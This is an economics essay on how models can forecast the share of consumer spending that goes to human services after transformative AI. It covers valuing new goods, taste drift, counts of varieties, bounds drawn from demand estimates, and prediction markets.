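AI could shift the balance towards machine-made goods by making research, and so invention, cheaper, and by increasing the stock of machines, which would make each new use for them more valuable. AI researchers could also invent sports, therapies and festivals for people to provide, but these would soon run short of people, whereas production of a popular machine-made good can grow with the supply of machines. Human services would also lose their protection once machines could do the same work. Trammell thinks that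 a preference for a provider only because they are human will prove weak, as nostalgia for the original Coke did. This seems more likely for a taxi ride than for a friend or a football match. He admits that even an effort costing a quintillion dollars might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Economic growth may not show for a long time whether new goods are reversing the shift towards human services. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates three futures, in which the labour share falls to zero, stays constant or rises to 100 per cent. Output per person follows nearly the same path in all three for 75 years. The model has a fixed set of tasks, and the paper leaves new goods that require new tasks to later research. The make-up of new spending and new jobs would be a better early sign, but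 Imas told Patel that economists are "not really tracking what jobs are getting created or destroyed".

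## How can a model allow for goods nobody has invented yet?

Trammell's main objection to forecasting with demand systems is that they include only goods people already buy. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he adds that models without new products overstate how far growth will shift people from consumption as a whole to other things.

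Economists can put a value on new goods once they appear, count the varieties of goods, let tastes change over time, or model people's wants instead of the goods that satisfy them. Each approach requires a different guess about the future, and some are easier to make than others.

### Pricing a good after it arrives

To compare the cost of living before and after a new product goes on sale, a statistician needs a price for the product in the earlier year, when nobody could buy it. The economist John Hicks suggested using the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought any. The launch then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

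Diewert and Feenstra, in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compare ways of finding the reservation price, at which demand for a new good falls to zero. Jerry Hausman, whose best-known case was the breakfast cereal Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, extended the demand curve in a straight line until sales reached zero. Feenstra had earlier assumed a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, under which people buy a little of the good at any price, so the reservation price is infinite. Feenstra's correction multiplies the price index by the older goods' share of current spending, raised to the power 1/(σ − 1).

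Suppose a new cereal takes 1 per cent of spending on cereals, and a 1 per cent rise in its price would cut its sales by 3 per cent. If the demand curve is a straight line, the reservation price is a third above the shop price, and the launch is worth 0.17 per cent of cereal spending to buyers. With Feenstra's correction and σ at 3, it is worth 0.50 per cent, three times as much. Sales at today's price fit both curves equally well, because the curves differ only at prices nobody has charged.

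The correction also breaks down when σ is below one, as it is in most estimates for broad sectors. With σ at 0.5, the formula implies that the new cereal raised the cost of living by 2 per cent, which makes no sense. It fails because, when σ is below one, no quantity of the old goods can fully make up for the lack of the new one. Trammell makes this point about Nordhaus's proposal to value a new product by the extra income that would make up for not having it. That income is easy to work out for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because people could buy two ordinary loaves instead. For a smartphone in a society where people can buy only horses, there may be no such income. The method therefore works best for new goods that closely resemble old ones, and these are the least likely to draw spending away from human services.

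Economists have data detailed enough to estimate demand for new products in only a few industries. Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *New Products*, address this by using share prices. They found that a listed company's shares rise by about 0.3 per cent on the day it announces a new product. They use these rises to estimate the profits investors expect, and a model of competition to estimate the effects on rivals and customers. In an early draft, they estimated the total gain from each year's new products at 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of American GDP. The estimate is about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in the October 2025 version, and 0.9 to 2.2 per cent in the abstract on Columbia Business School's website. The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest, although all come from the same project and basic method.

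Economists can use share prices to value a product on the day a company announces it, before anyone has bought it, but not before someone has invented it. The total value also measures how much better off people are, not where they spend their money. A new drug could be very valuable to patients and still reduce health spending if it replaced an expensive operation.

### Goods that exist but cost too much

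Some future purchases are easier to foresee because the good already exists but most people can't afford it. In *Incorporating non-unitary income elasticities, choke prices and choke incomes*, Markusen (2026) shows how to include such goods in large simulation models. A choke price is the price above which a household buys none of a good, and a choke income is the income below which it buys none.

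Markusen gets these thresholds by assuming that each household has a free substitute for the good. Nobody has to watch a three-and-a-half-hour American football game, for instance, because people can go for a walk or watch birds. Suppose a household wants to devote a tenth of its resources to entertainment, which costs $50 an hour, and has 100 hours a year of free entertainment that it likes just as much. In the simplest version of Markusen's model, the hours it buys are a tenth of its income divided by $50, minus 90:

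| Yearly income | Hours bought | Share of income | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 or less | 0 | 0% | – |
| $50,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| $90,000 | 90 | 5% | 2 |
| $450,000 | 810 | 9% | 1.1 |

People start to buy the good at an income of $45,000, the choke income. Its income elasticity is very high just above that level and then falls quickly towards one, so an economist who estimated the elasticity soon after people began to buy the good would greatly overestimate its later growth. As in Stone-Geary demand, the good's share of spending also has a ceiling, here 10 per cent. Markusen's alternative demand system keeps the ratio between goods' income elasticities the same at every income, but it has no choke points.

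He also shows how to include a technology that producers know about but don't yet use. In his example, a country can make its own version of an imported good at 15 per cent above the import price, so production starts once imports rise in price by 15 per cent. A modeller could treat a robot nanny the same way. If it cost 15 per cent more than a human nanny, families would switch when nannies' wages rose by more than that. This assumes parents think the two are equally good, which Imas doubts.

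Markusen says that one of two main difficulties with his approach is setting thresholds for goods that nobody yet makes or trades, though he expects modellers to solve it. Modellers usually fix purchases that are zero today at zero for ever. They could at least ask engineers to estimate the cost of a robot nanny and ask parents what they would pay for one, but they can't do this for a good that nobody has thought of.

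### Counting varieties

A modeller can represent future goods by their number, without describing them. If all varieties have the same price and appeal equally to buyers, each one receives the same spending, and the human services share equals the human fraction of all varieties. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent. If the number of machine-made varieties rises 32-fold and nothing else changes, the human services share falls to 1/33, or 3 per cent. If human varieties also rise 16-fold, it falls only to 16/48, or 33 per cent. The share in this model depends on the ratio of human to machine-made varieties, not on the overall pace of invention.

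Equal prices are unlikely after transformative AI. If a human variety cost twice as much as a machine-made one and σ were 2, buyers would spend half as much on the human variety as on the machine-made one, and the human share of spending would fall from 33 per cent to 20 per cent.

A less visible assumption is that buyers switch between a concert and a video game as readily as between two video games. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution is 3 among machine-made varieties and 3 among human ones, but takes a different value, σ, between the two groups. An n-fold rise in machine varieties then multiplies the ratio of machine to human spending by n^((σ − 1)/2), which gives these human services shares:

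| σ between human and machine varieties | Machine varieties rise 32-fold | Human varieties also rise 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 54% |

The same 32-fold rise in machine varieties can cut the human services share to 3 per cent or raise it to 70, depending on which wants the new goods serve. If they only improve on other machine goods, they make machine goods better value as a group, much as a lower price would. When σ is below one, the group that becomes better value takes a smaller share of spending, so the human services share rises. To lower that share, new machine goods have to replace human services or satisfy a new want.

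It is also hard to say what counts as a variety. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, point out that access to even a great many obscure songs may add little for listeners who already have close substitutes, though a count of songs would show a huge increase in variety. Trammell would count only goods that differ enough from existing ones to raise the maximum satisfaction people could get, however much they spent. That is the right measure for his argument, but no statistical office keeps a list of such goods.

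He suggests estimating the growth of this range from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will mean less to them later, unless they also expect new things to buy. In his model,

interest rate = impatience + γ × (growth of consumption − growth of the product range)

where γ measures how quickly people tire of having more of the same goods. Suppose the interest rate is 3 per cent, impatience accounts for 1 point of it, and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. If γ is 2, the product range must be growing by 1 per cent a year, and if γ is 4, by 1.5 per cent. But people might also keep saving because they expect to develop expensive habits or to compete with richer neighbours, and Trammell does not claim that new products are the main reason. The calculation also gives one growth rate for the whole range, while a forecast of the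 human services share needs separate rates for human and machine varieties.

### Letting tastes drift

The share equation for nonhomothetic CES demand ends with a constant for tastes, which economists usually hold fixed. If a modeller lets it change every year, it can represent new goods without naming any of them. Write h for human services and m for machine-made goods, and let "drift" be the yearly percentage by which new goods lower the ratio of human to machine spending at given prices and real consumption. The share equation then becomes, in yearly growth rates,

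growth of (share h / share m) = (1 − σ) × growth of (price h / price m) + (1 − σ)(ε_h − ε_m) × growth of C − drift

As before, C is the index of real consumption, and each ε determines how strongly demand responds to it. At constant relative prices the first term on the right is zero, so the human services share falls if

drift > (1 − σ)(ε_h − ε_m) × growth of C

The right-hand side is the break-even drift. Nobody has estimated ε for human services, so the best that anyone can do for now is to borrow the values for services and manufacturing from Comin and colleagues. If C grows by 5 per cent a year, their household estimates give a break-even of 0.74 × 0.65 × 5, or 2.4 per cent a year. Their country estimates give 0.43 × 0.17 × 5, or 0.4 per cent. This table starts with a human services share of 20 per cent and shows the share after fifty years, when C has risen about twelvefold:

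| Drift towards machine goods | Household estimates | Country estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 23% |
| 1% a year | 34% | 15% |
| 3% a year | 16% | 6% |

A drift of 1 per cent a year reverses the forecast under one set of estimates but not the other. Markusen's estimates for American consumers from 1950 to 2024 are closer to the household estimates. His average income elasticities are 1.17 for services and 0.775 for goods. If total spending, rather than C, grew by 5 per cent a year, the break-even drift would be 5 per cent times the difference between these elasticities, or 2.0 per cent.

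Changing prices can move the break-even much further. If the price of human services rose by 5 per cent a year relative to machine-made goods, the break-even would be 6.1 per cent with the household estimates and 2.5 per cent with the country estimates. This strengthens Imas's case as long as σ is below one.

In the version of the model that treats all varieties alike, a 32-fold rise in machine varieties over fifty years amounts to a drift of 6.9 per cent a year, well above the break-even at constant prices. If human varieties also rise 16-fold, the net drift falls to 1.4 per cent a year, between the two break-evens.

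Past data contain some information about drift in tastes. Comin and colleagues added a separate constant for each region and each quarter in one version of their household estimates, which absorbs any drift that all households share. With these constants, the gap in ε between services and manufacturing rose from 0.65 to 0.82, which would raise the break-even at 5 per cent growth to 2.8 per cent. Their country estimates include a constant for each country but none for each year, so a worldwide drift in tastes would appear as part of the income or price effect. This might help explain why the income effect is so much weaker in the country data. If the household estimates capture the true income effect and the country estimates capture that effect minus drift, then past drift moved tastes away from services by about 0.4 per cent a year for each 1 per cent of growth in C. This is only a guess,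 because the two sets of estimates also differ in countries, years and what they measure.

Some modellers already change demand parameters by hand. *Modelling consumption and constructing long-term baselines in final demand* (Delzeit, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reviews simulation models of whole economies, many of them used to study climate policy over several decades. At least seven change their demand parameters during the simulation. In iPETS, the modellers guess a path for incomes, set budget shares to suit those incomes, run the model, and repeat with the incomes it produces. Users of the Japanese AIM model update the shares of different energy technologies every year to reflect which ones will be available. IGEM, a model of the American economy, has a separate term, very close to a drifting constant, for past trends in spending that prices don't explain.

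These adjustments can be large. In the G-RDEM model, allowing the income elasticities of staple crops to fall as people got richer reduced consumption of those crops by 14 per cent after forty years. But modellers partly choose the result, because they set the parameters to produce budget shares they consider reasonable. For poorer countries, they can use richer countries' spending as a guide. MIT's EPPA model, for instance, moves food spending in developing countries towards the pattern of industrial ones. No country has transformative AI yet, so modellers have no similar guide to spending after it.

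A modeller who can choose the drift freely can produce any human services share. The equation is more useful for working out how much drift a given forecast requires. The share falls if the drift is above the break-even and rises if it is below, so forecasters should be able to defend the drift their forecast implies.

### Modelling wants instead of goods

In the 1960s, the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. A car and a carriage both provide speed, privacy and status, but in different proportions. On this view, a new good is usually a new mixture of familiar characteristics, so an economist who knows what people will pay for each characteristic can estimate demand for a good before anyone makes it. Trajtenberg used this approach to value innovations in CT scanners, estimating how much buyers cared about the qualities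 that changed from one scanner to the next.

For long-run forecasts, a modeller could go further and start from lasting wants, such as health, company, status and rest. She would forecast how much people spend on each want, then how much of that goes to human services. All the figures here are invented:

| Want | Share of spending today | Share of spending later | Part that goes to human services today |
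|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Company | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Status | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Rest and entertainment | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Food, shelter and transport | 40% | 15% | 5% |

Multiplying the columns gives a human services share of 25 per cent today. If the last column stays the same, the share rises to 35 per cent as people get richer. If machines also take over half of the human part of every want, the share falls to 18 per cent. It stays at 25 per cent if the human part falls by 29 per cent. The modeller doesn't have to add a new want when someone invents a robot companion, but still has to guess how much of the spending on company would go to robots.

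The approach is worth using only if wants are more stable than goods, and there is some evidence that they are. Statistical categories such as food, medical care and recreation are rough stand-ins for wants. Delzeit and colleagues report that in 2005 food, drink and tobacco took 49 per cent of spending in low-income countries, 31 per cent in middle-income ones and 20 per cent in high-income ones. For recreation the shares were 3, 6 and 10 per cent, and for medical care 5, 6 and 9 per cent. Studies of 1996 and 2005 found almost the same American income elasticities for recreation (1.28 and 1.25) and medical care (1.24 and 1.21), although the estimate for meat rose from 0.10 to 0.34. But nine years is a short time, and the definition of food also changed between the two studies.

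Over longer periods, people have kept wanting the same things, but their demand for those things has not responded to income in the same way. Delzeit and colleagues cite Roger Fouquet's work on energy in Britain, which treats light, heat and travel as the things people want and candles, coal and petrol as ways of getting them. The income elasticities of these wants rose and then fell as the country grew richer. A model that included light as a want would not have needed a new entry for the light bulb, but it would have forecast demand wrongly if it had assumed a constant elasticity.

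Limits on time may be more stable than elasticities. Imaclim-R, another model in the review, caps the time people spend travelling each day, using a limit its modellers took from studies of actual travel. Faster vehicles then let people go further in the same time. A similar limit on the hours people want to spend in company would build Trammell's point about time into the model. Time diaries could help to set this limit, though they would not show how many of those hours people would pay for.

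Statistics on spending also record what people buy but not why. A restaurant meal satisfies hunger, the wish for company and perhaps the wish for status, and there is no obvious way to divide its price among them. Spending on health is easier to measure because health has its own accounts.

Some inventions might not fit any list of wants. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell mentioned immortality pills and wires to the head that give people "mind-blowing joy". The wires would satisfy several wants at once, or make people stop caring about them, and past spending on health and companionship would then be little help in forecasting. He also thinks AI could push invention towards more copies of familiar things. Wants measured today would then be a better guide to future spending.

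### The labour content of new goods

Economists could more easily choose a variety count or a drift rate if they knew whether past inventions had favoured labour-intensive or capital-intensive goods. They don't seem to have measured this directly. The closest evidence is Jaravel's finding, in *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017), that companies introduced more new products for high-income households as demand from those households grew.

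Jaravel's finding, combined with Hubmer's that luxuries have a high labour content, is only weak evidence that invention has favoured labour-intensive goods. Jaravel studied retail products, and an expensive craft beer may need hardly more labour than a cheap one. Hubmer's labour-intensive luxuries are mostly services such as restaurants and education. Carvalho and colleagues' finding that the very rich buy less from innovative firms is evidence against the idea.

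Economists could get a better answer by matching new products to the labour content of the industries that make them. Part of the data exists, because Mukherjee and colleagues have identified 79,444 product announcements between 1989 and 2015. But the announcements come only from publicly traded companies, which leaves out most of the tutors, therapists and small restaurants that might invent new human services.

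## What bounds can the models credibly give?

A forecaster who can't defend a single figure for the human services share may still be able to defend a range. The econometrician Charles Manski recommends building ranges in steps, starting with assumptions that nobody disputes and then adding stronger ones. Readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range and stop at the last one they believe. Manski calls this approach partial identification because evidence can limit a quantity to a range without determining its exact value.

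Even today's share can only be given as a range, because nobody has measured it. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of consumer spending clearly goes to human services such as concerts and therapy, and 60 per cent clearly goes to other things such as rent and flour. The remaining 30 per cent goes to services such as nursing and restaurant meals, where buyers may or may not care whether a person provides them. Without further assumptions, the human services share lies between 10 and 40 per cent. If surveys showed that buyers want a person for at least a third of the unclear spending, the range would narrow to between 20 and 40 per cent. A forecaster who starts from 25 per cent has assumed that buyers want a person for exactly half of the unclear spending.

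### What arithmetic can rule out

By definition,

human services share = (hours of human service × price per hour) / total spending

The price per hour is everything that buyers pay for an hour of the provider's time, including the room and the equipment. Suppose the average adult provides 250 hours of human services a year, about five a week, and buyers pay $40 an hour. That comes to $10,000, or 20 per cent of average spending of $50,000. Average spending then rises 100-fold, to $5 million in constant dollars:

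| Hours per adult | Price per hour | Human services share |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $40 | 0.2% |
| 2,500 | $40 | 2% |
| 2,500 | $400 | 20% |
| 250 | $4,000 | 20% |
| 2,500 | $2,000 | 100% |

The number of hours people can spend providing human services is limited. Working 2,500 hours a year would mean 48 hours a week for every adult, and nobody has more than about 5,800 waking hours a year. The price of an hour has no such limit, so arithmetic alone can't rule out any share from 0 to 100 per cent. If total spending rises 100-fold, as it does here, and hours don't change, human services keep their share only if the price of an hour also rises 100-fold.

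Some providers already bring in far more than $4,000 an hour. A singer who performs for two hours to 20,000 people at $50 a ticket brings in $500,000 an hour. Music lessons could cost $4,000 an hour only if teachers refused to work for less, which depends largely on who owns the machines. A teacher who gets millions of dollars a year from machines she owns may want thousands to teach for an hour. If a few people own all the machines, everyone else has to earn a living from human services, and competition between them could keep the price near $40.

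Any forecast of the share therefore includes a forecast of this price, stated or not. If adults will provide at most 2,500 hours a year, at no more than $400 an hour, the share can be at most 20 per cent.

### What consistent choices can rule out

A stronger assumption is that tastes are stable and people choose consistently. If a household buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it should not later pick the second basket while the first is still affordable. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford combined this rule with Engel curves from British household surveys to bound what people would buy at new prices, without assuming a formula for demand.

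Suppose every household, rich or poor, spends 20 per cent of its budget on human services and the rest on machine-made goods. AI then cuts the price of machine-made goods by 90 per cent and leaves the price of human services unchanged. To find out what a household with $50,000 might do, we can compare it with a richer household that spent $178,600 before the price cut. The richer household bought $35,700 of human services and $142,900 of machine-made goods, a basket that now costs about $50,000.

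The $50,000 household can afford that basket. If it spent more than $35,700 on human services instead, it would be choosing a basket that the richer household could have bought before the price cut, with money left over, but rejected. Two households with the same tastes would not make those two choices. Human services can therefore take at most 71 per cent of the new budget, which is also the share they would take if people never switched between the two kinds of goods.

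This example has no lower bound, because the household might spend nearly everything on the cheap goods. Surveys taken at other prices would narrow the range, especially if those prices were close to the new ones, but after transformative AI, relative prices may be far from any on record. The method also requires data on people already rich enough to buy the comparison basket. Many households have 3.6 times the average budget, but few have 100 times, and those few may have unusual tastes. New goods cause a more basic problem, since nobody can have turned down a basket that included a good not yet invented.

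### Carrying the estimates forward

Economists get much narrower ranges by choosing a formula for demand and estimating it. Comin and colleagues did this with nonhomothetic CES, using one set of data on countries and another on American households. Start with a budget split 70 to 30 between services and manufactured goods, and suppose real consumption, C, rises 100-fold at constant relative prices. The services share then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and on the gap in the income parameter, ε, between services and manufactured goods:

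| | Country estimates | Household estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 77% | 96% |
| Gap in ε anywhere in its 95% interval | 73–88% | 93–97% |
| σ also anywhere in its 95% interval | 72–94% | 92–98% |

The two ranges in the middle row don't overlap, yet a reader who saw only one of them would think the question almost settled. A 95 per cent interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that countries and households behave differently or that the formula is wrong for both.

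The country intervals are also rough. Comin and colleagues found them by redrawing their sample of countries 50 times, so one or two unusual draws largely determine where each interval ends. For rich countries alone, the best estimate of the services share after a 100-fold rise in C is 86 per cent, and the interval for the gap in ε gives a range of 72 to 94 per cent. With controls for trade, the range for the same countries is 75 to over 99 per cent.

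If total spending rises 100-fold, instead of C, the best estimates are 76 and 91 per cent.

These figures cover all services, and the human part could be anything from none to almost all of them. A services share of 77 per cent therefore allows a human services share from 0 to about 77 per cent, and a larger predicted shift to services, to 96 per cent, widens that range to between 0 and about 96 per cent. The human services share could even exceed the upper end, because it includes goods such as handmade furniture, which the services share excludes.

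A forecaster could assume that human services will keep their present share of spending on services. If they now take 20 of the 70 per cent that goes to services, their share of all spending would rise to 22 per cent under the country estimates and 27 per cent under the household estimates. But both figures would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

### Other formulas and new goods

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Under Stone-Geary demand, whose income effects fade, services in a rich country would stay close to 70 per cent of spending however rich people became. In Boppart's system, with the illustrative income effect used earlier, services would reach 88 per cent if spending rose 100-fold. Because all three systems fit a good deal of past data, a careful forecaster would have to report a range of about 70 to 98 per cent.

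New goods widen the range much further. If the 100-fold rise takes fifty years and new goods shift tastes by up to 3 per cent a year, either towards services or away from them, the forecast share of spending on services ranges from 34 to 99 per cent. Nobody has measured this shift, so the 3 per cent is only an illustration. At up to 6 per cent a year, the range would run from about 10 per cent to nearly 100.

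The analysis so far assumes constant relative prices, but these are likely to change if machines make goods cheaper while people still provide many of the services. Without an estimate of σ for human services, a forecaster can't tell whether a rise in their relative price would raise or lower their share of spending, and has to allow for both.

### How far ahead can statisticians see?

Statisticians can also set a range by measuring how much a quantity has changed in the past. This is hard over long periods because there are so few of them. The data from 1947 to 2014 contain only two complete, non-overlapping 25-year periods.

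Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, ignore short-run movements by reducing each series to its average and twelve slow waves, which capture swings lasting about 11 years or longer. Since nobody knows how long a spell of slow or fast growth tends to last, they average over many possibilities. They then widen some of the resulting prediction intervals to keep them reliable even if such spells last much longer than the data suggest.

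Their 90 per cent interval for average growth in American consumption per person over 75 years runs from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent a year, and the widened version runs from −0.6 to 3.4 per cent. These ranges imply that consumption per person in 2089 would be between 2 and 8.5 times its 2014 level, or between 0.6 and 12 times in the widened version.

At constant prices, putting the range from 2 to 8.5 into the demand equations raises the services share from 70 per cent to between 71 and 73 per cent with the country estimates, and to between 74 and 82 per cent with the household estimates. So if growth were ordinary and tastes and relative prices changed little, an economist could give a fairly narrow range for the services share over 75 years.

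Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether intervals of this kind contain the outcome as often as they should, which for a 68 per cent interval is about 68 per cent of the time. They used 136 series from up to 18 countries, each covering roughly 150 years. Starting with 48 years of data, they made forecasts for the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

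At 10 years, a simple model that lets growth return gradually to its average came close to being reliable. In half of the tests on growth rates and similar series, its intervals contained between 61 and 80 per cent of the outcomes. At 25 years, the range was 53 to 78 per cent. At 50 years, none of the six models tested was reliable, including three that Müller and Watson had designed for long horizons.

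Investment as a share of GDP is the only spending share among the ten variables. Lunsford and West group it with interest rates and exchange rates, which show little tendency to return to an average. The best model for that group at 10 and 25 years was a random walk, which predicts no change, with an error that grows with the square root of time. The human services share may well follow the same pattern, but no one has a long enough record of it to check.

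A change of regime can make any of these methods fail. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who has data only from the turbulent years since 1901. Her 67 per cent interval for growth over the next 46 years would have been 0.1 to 3.7 per cent a year. Actual growth was 2.1 per cent, but the economy had become so much calmer that an interval a third as wide would have been enough. Transformative AI could cause the opposite error, an interval that is too narrow. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent a year, the economy would be 1.2 times as large after ten years at the low end and 16 times as large at the high end.

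### Ten years, thirty years and the limit

The table below combines these layers for an economy in which C grows by 5 per cent a year at constant relative prices. Services again start at 70 per cent. Human services start between 10 and 40 per cent, as in the example at the start of the section, and are again assumed to have the same income effects as services.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the limit |
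|---|---|---|---|
| Services: country estimates, 95% interval for the gap in ε | 70–73% | 71–77% | 100% |
| Services: either set of estimates | 70–76% | 71–85% | 100% |
| Services: tastes also drift by up to 3% a year either way | 64–81% | 50–93% | 0% or 100% |
| Human services: same assumptions | 8–54% | 5–79% | 0% or 100% |

The ten-year range for human services' share of spending is 46 percentage points wide, but 30 of those points come from uncertainty about today's share. Better data on what people buy now, and why, would therefore improve a ten-year forecast more than a better demand system would. The thirty-year range is 74 points wide, and drift in tastes matters much more. If the relative price of human services also rose by 5 per cent a year, and σ could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.5, the thirty-year range would be 2 to 92 per cent.

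In the limit, the models give a share of 0 or 100 per cent unless opposing effects cancel exactly, so a tiny change in a parameter can move the answer from one to the other. In the calculations by Duernecker and colleagues, for example, with their fitted elasticity of 1.029 and past rates of productivity growth, substitution lowers spending on stagnant services, such as hospitals, relative to progressive ones by about 0.06 per cent a year. If real consumption grows by 1 per cent a year, the income effect raises the same ratio by about 0.10 per cent a year.

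The net effect is so small that the ratio would take some 1,600 years to double. An elasticity of 1.06 would reverse the direction of the effect. Duernecker and colleagues also report that a version with an elasticity of exactly one and no difference in income effects, in which the ratio never changes, fits the data almost as well. Seventy years of American data are therefore compatible with stagnant services growing to fill the service sector, keeping their share of it or disappearing.

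The categories do not stay fixed long enough for the economy to reach such limits. Between the periods 1947 to 1983 and 1983 to 2019, 15 of the 37 service industries studied switched between stagnant and progressive. Those industries made up about a fifth of the service sector. The projections also depend on which past growth rates are used. If each sector's productivity grows as it did from 1979 to 2019, the economy in the model becomes 1.9 times as productive by 2089. With growth rates from 2007 to 2019, it becomes 1.4 times as productive.

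### Working backwards from scenarios

In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas said that individual economists' predictions are "not necessarily very useful", because the profession has a poor record. He would rather start from an outcome, such as a labour share of zero, and ask what could have produced it. Economists would write down a model for each outcome and identify which measurements would distinguish the models.

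The same can be done for the human services share. Suppose it starts at 20 per cent, and over thirty years real consumption and the relative price of human services both rise tenfold. As in the earlier illustration of Imas's argument, let the income effect multiply the ratio of human to other spending by the fourth root of the rise in real consumption. Each outcome then requires either a particular elasticity of substitution or, if the elasticity is 0.5, a particular drift in tastes:

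| Human services share after thirty years | Elasticity needed if tastes don't drift | Yearly drift needed if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 11% towards machine-made goods |
| 20% | 1.25 | 6% towards machine-made goods |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1% towards machine-made goods |
| 80% | 0.05 | 3.5% towards human services |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and no drift, the share would be 58 per cent. A share of 80 per cent requires either that buyers hardly ever accept a machine, however cheap, or that inventors favour human services for thirty years. A share of 5 per cent requires either that buyers switch to machines very readily or that new machine-made goods arrive very fast.

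The surveys Imas proposes would measure the elasticity. If the estimate were near 0.5 among people who had tried good machine nurses and tutors, anyone forecasting a 5 per cent share would have to explain why new goods would shift tastes by 11 per cent a year. An estimate near 2 would make a 50 per cent share equally hard to defend.

A weakness of scenarios is that an economist can write one for any outcome. A student choosing between nursing and engineering also needs to know how likely each outcome is.

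### Surveys and prediction markets

Imas would get probabilities by combining many people's forecasts. He told Patel that Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh had found, in a new post, that economists disagree about the labour market in every direction. The post, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), draws its evidence on disagreement mainly from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, and contains no survey of its own.

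The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026. The AI experts tended to expect faster economic growth than the economists did. In the working paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), including Trammell, found that the experts' disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

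If that is right, faster or slower progress in AI will not settle the argument between Imas and Trammell. Two economists could agree on when robots will be able to do a nurse's job and still disagree about whether patients will want robot nurses. The spread of answers in a survey is also a poor guide to the range of possible outcomes, because economists who learned the same models may make the same mistakes, and these participants had little to lose by being wrong.

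Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want AI companies and philanthropists to pay for prediction markets, so that forecasters have money at stake. People would buy contracts that pay out if, for example, employment in an occupation falls below a set number. Traders can profit by finding out more, and the price becomes a running estimate of the probability. Prizes are a cheaper alternative. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines forecasts from a competition which, according to a Metaculus employee's comment under the post, has a $35,000 prize pool. The median forecast is that total American employment will be 1 per cent higher in 2027, 0.5 per cent lower in 2030 and 4 per cent lower in 2035.

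Neither method forecasts far into the future. The post proposes contracts lasting one, two and five years, because traders who tie up money for longer expect at least the interest they could have earned elsewhere. At 4 per cent a year, $100 left in a thirty-year contract would have to return $324 to break even. A trader commented under the post that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implied high confidence but contained no new information.

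A contract also needs an official figure to decide who wins, and there is none for the human services share. The closest substitute is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figures on jobs and wages in about 830 occupations. Traders could bet on the number of childcare workers in 2031, for example. But if that number held up, it would still be unclear whether parents preferred human carers or had not yet found a robot they trusted.
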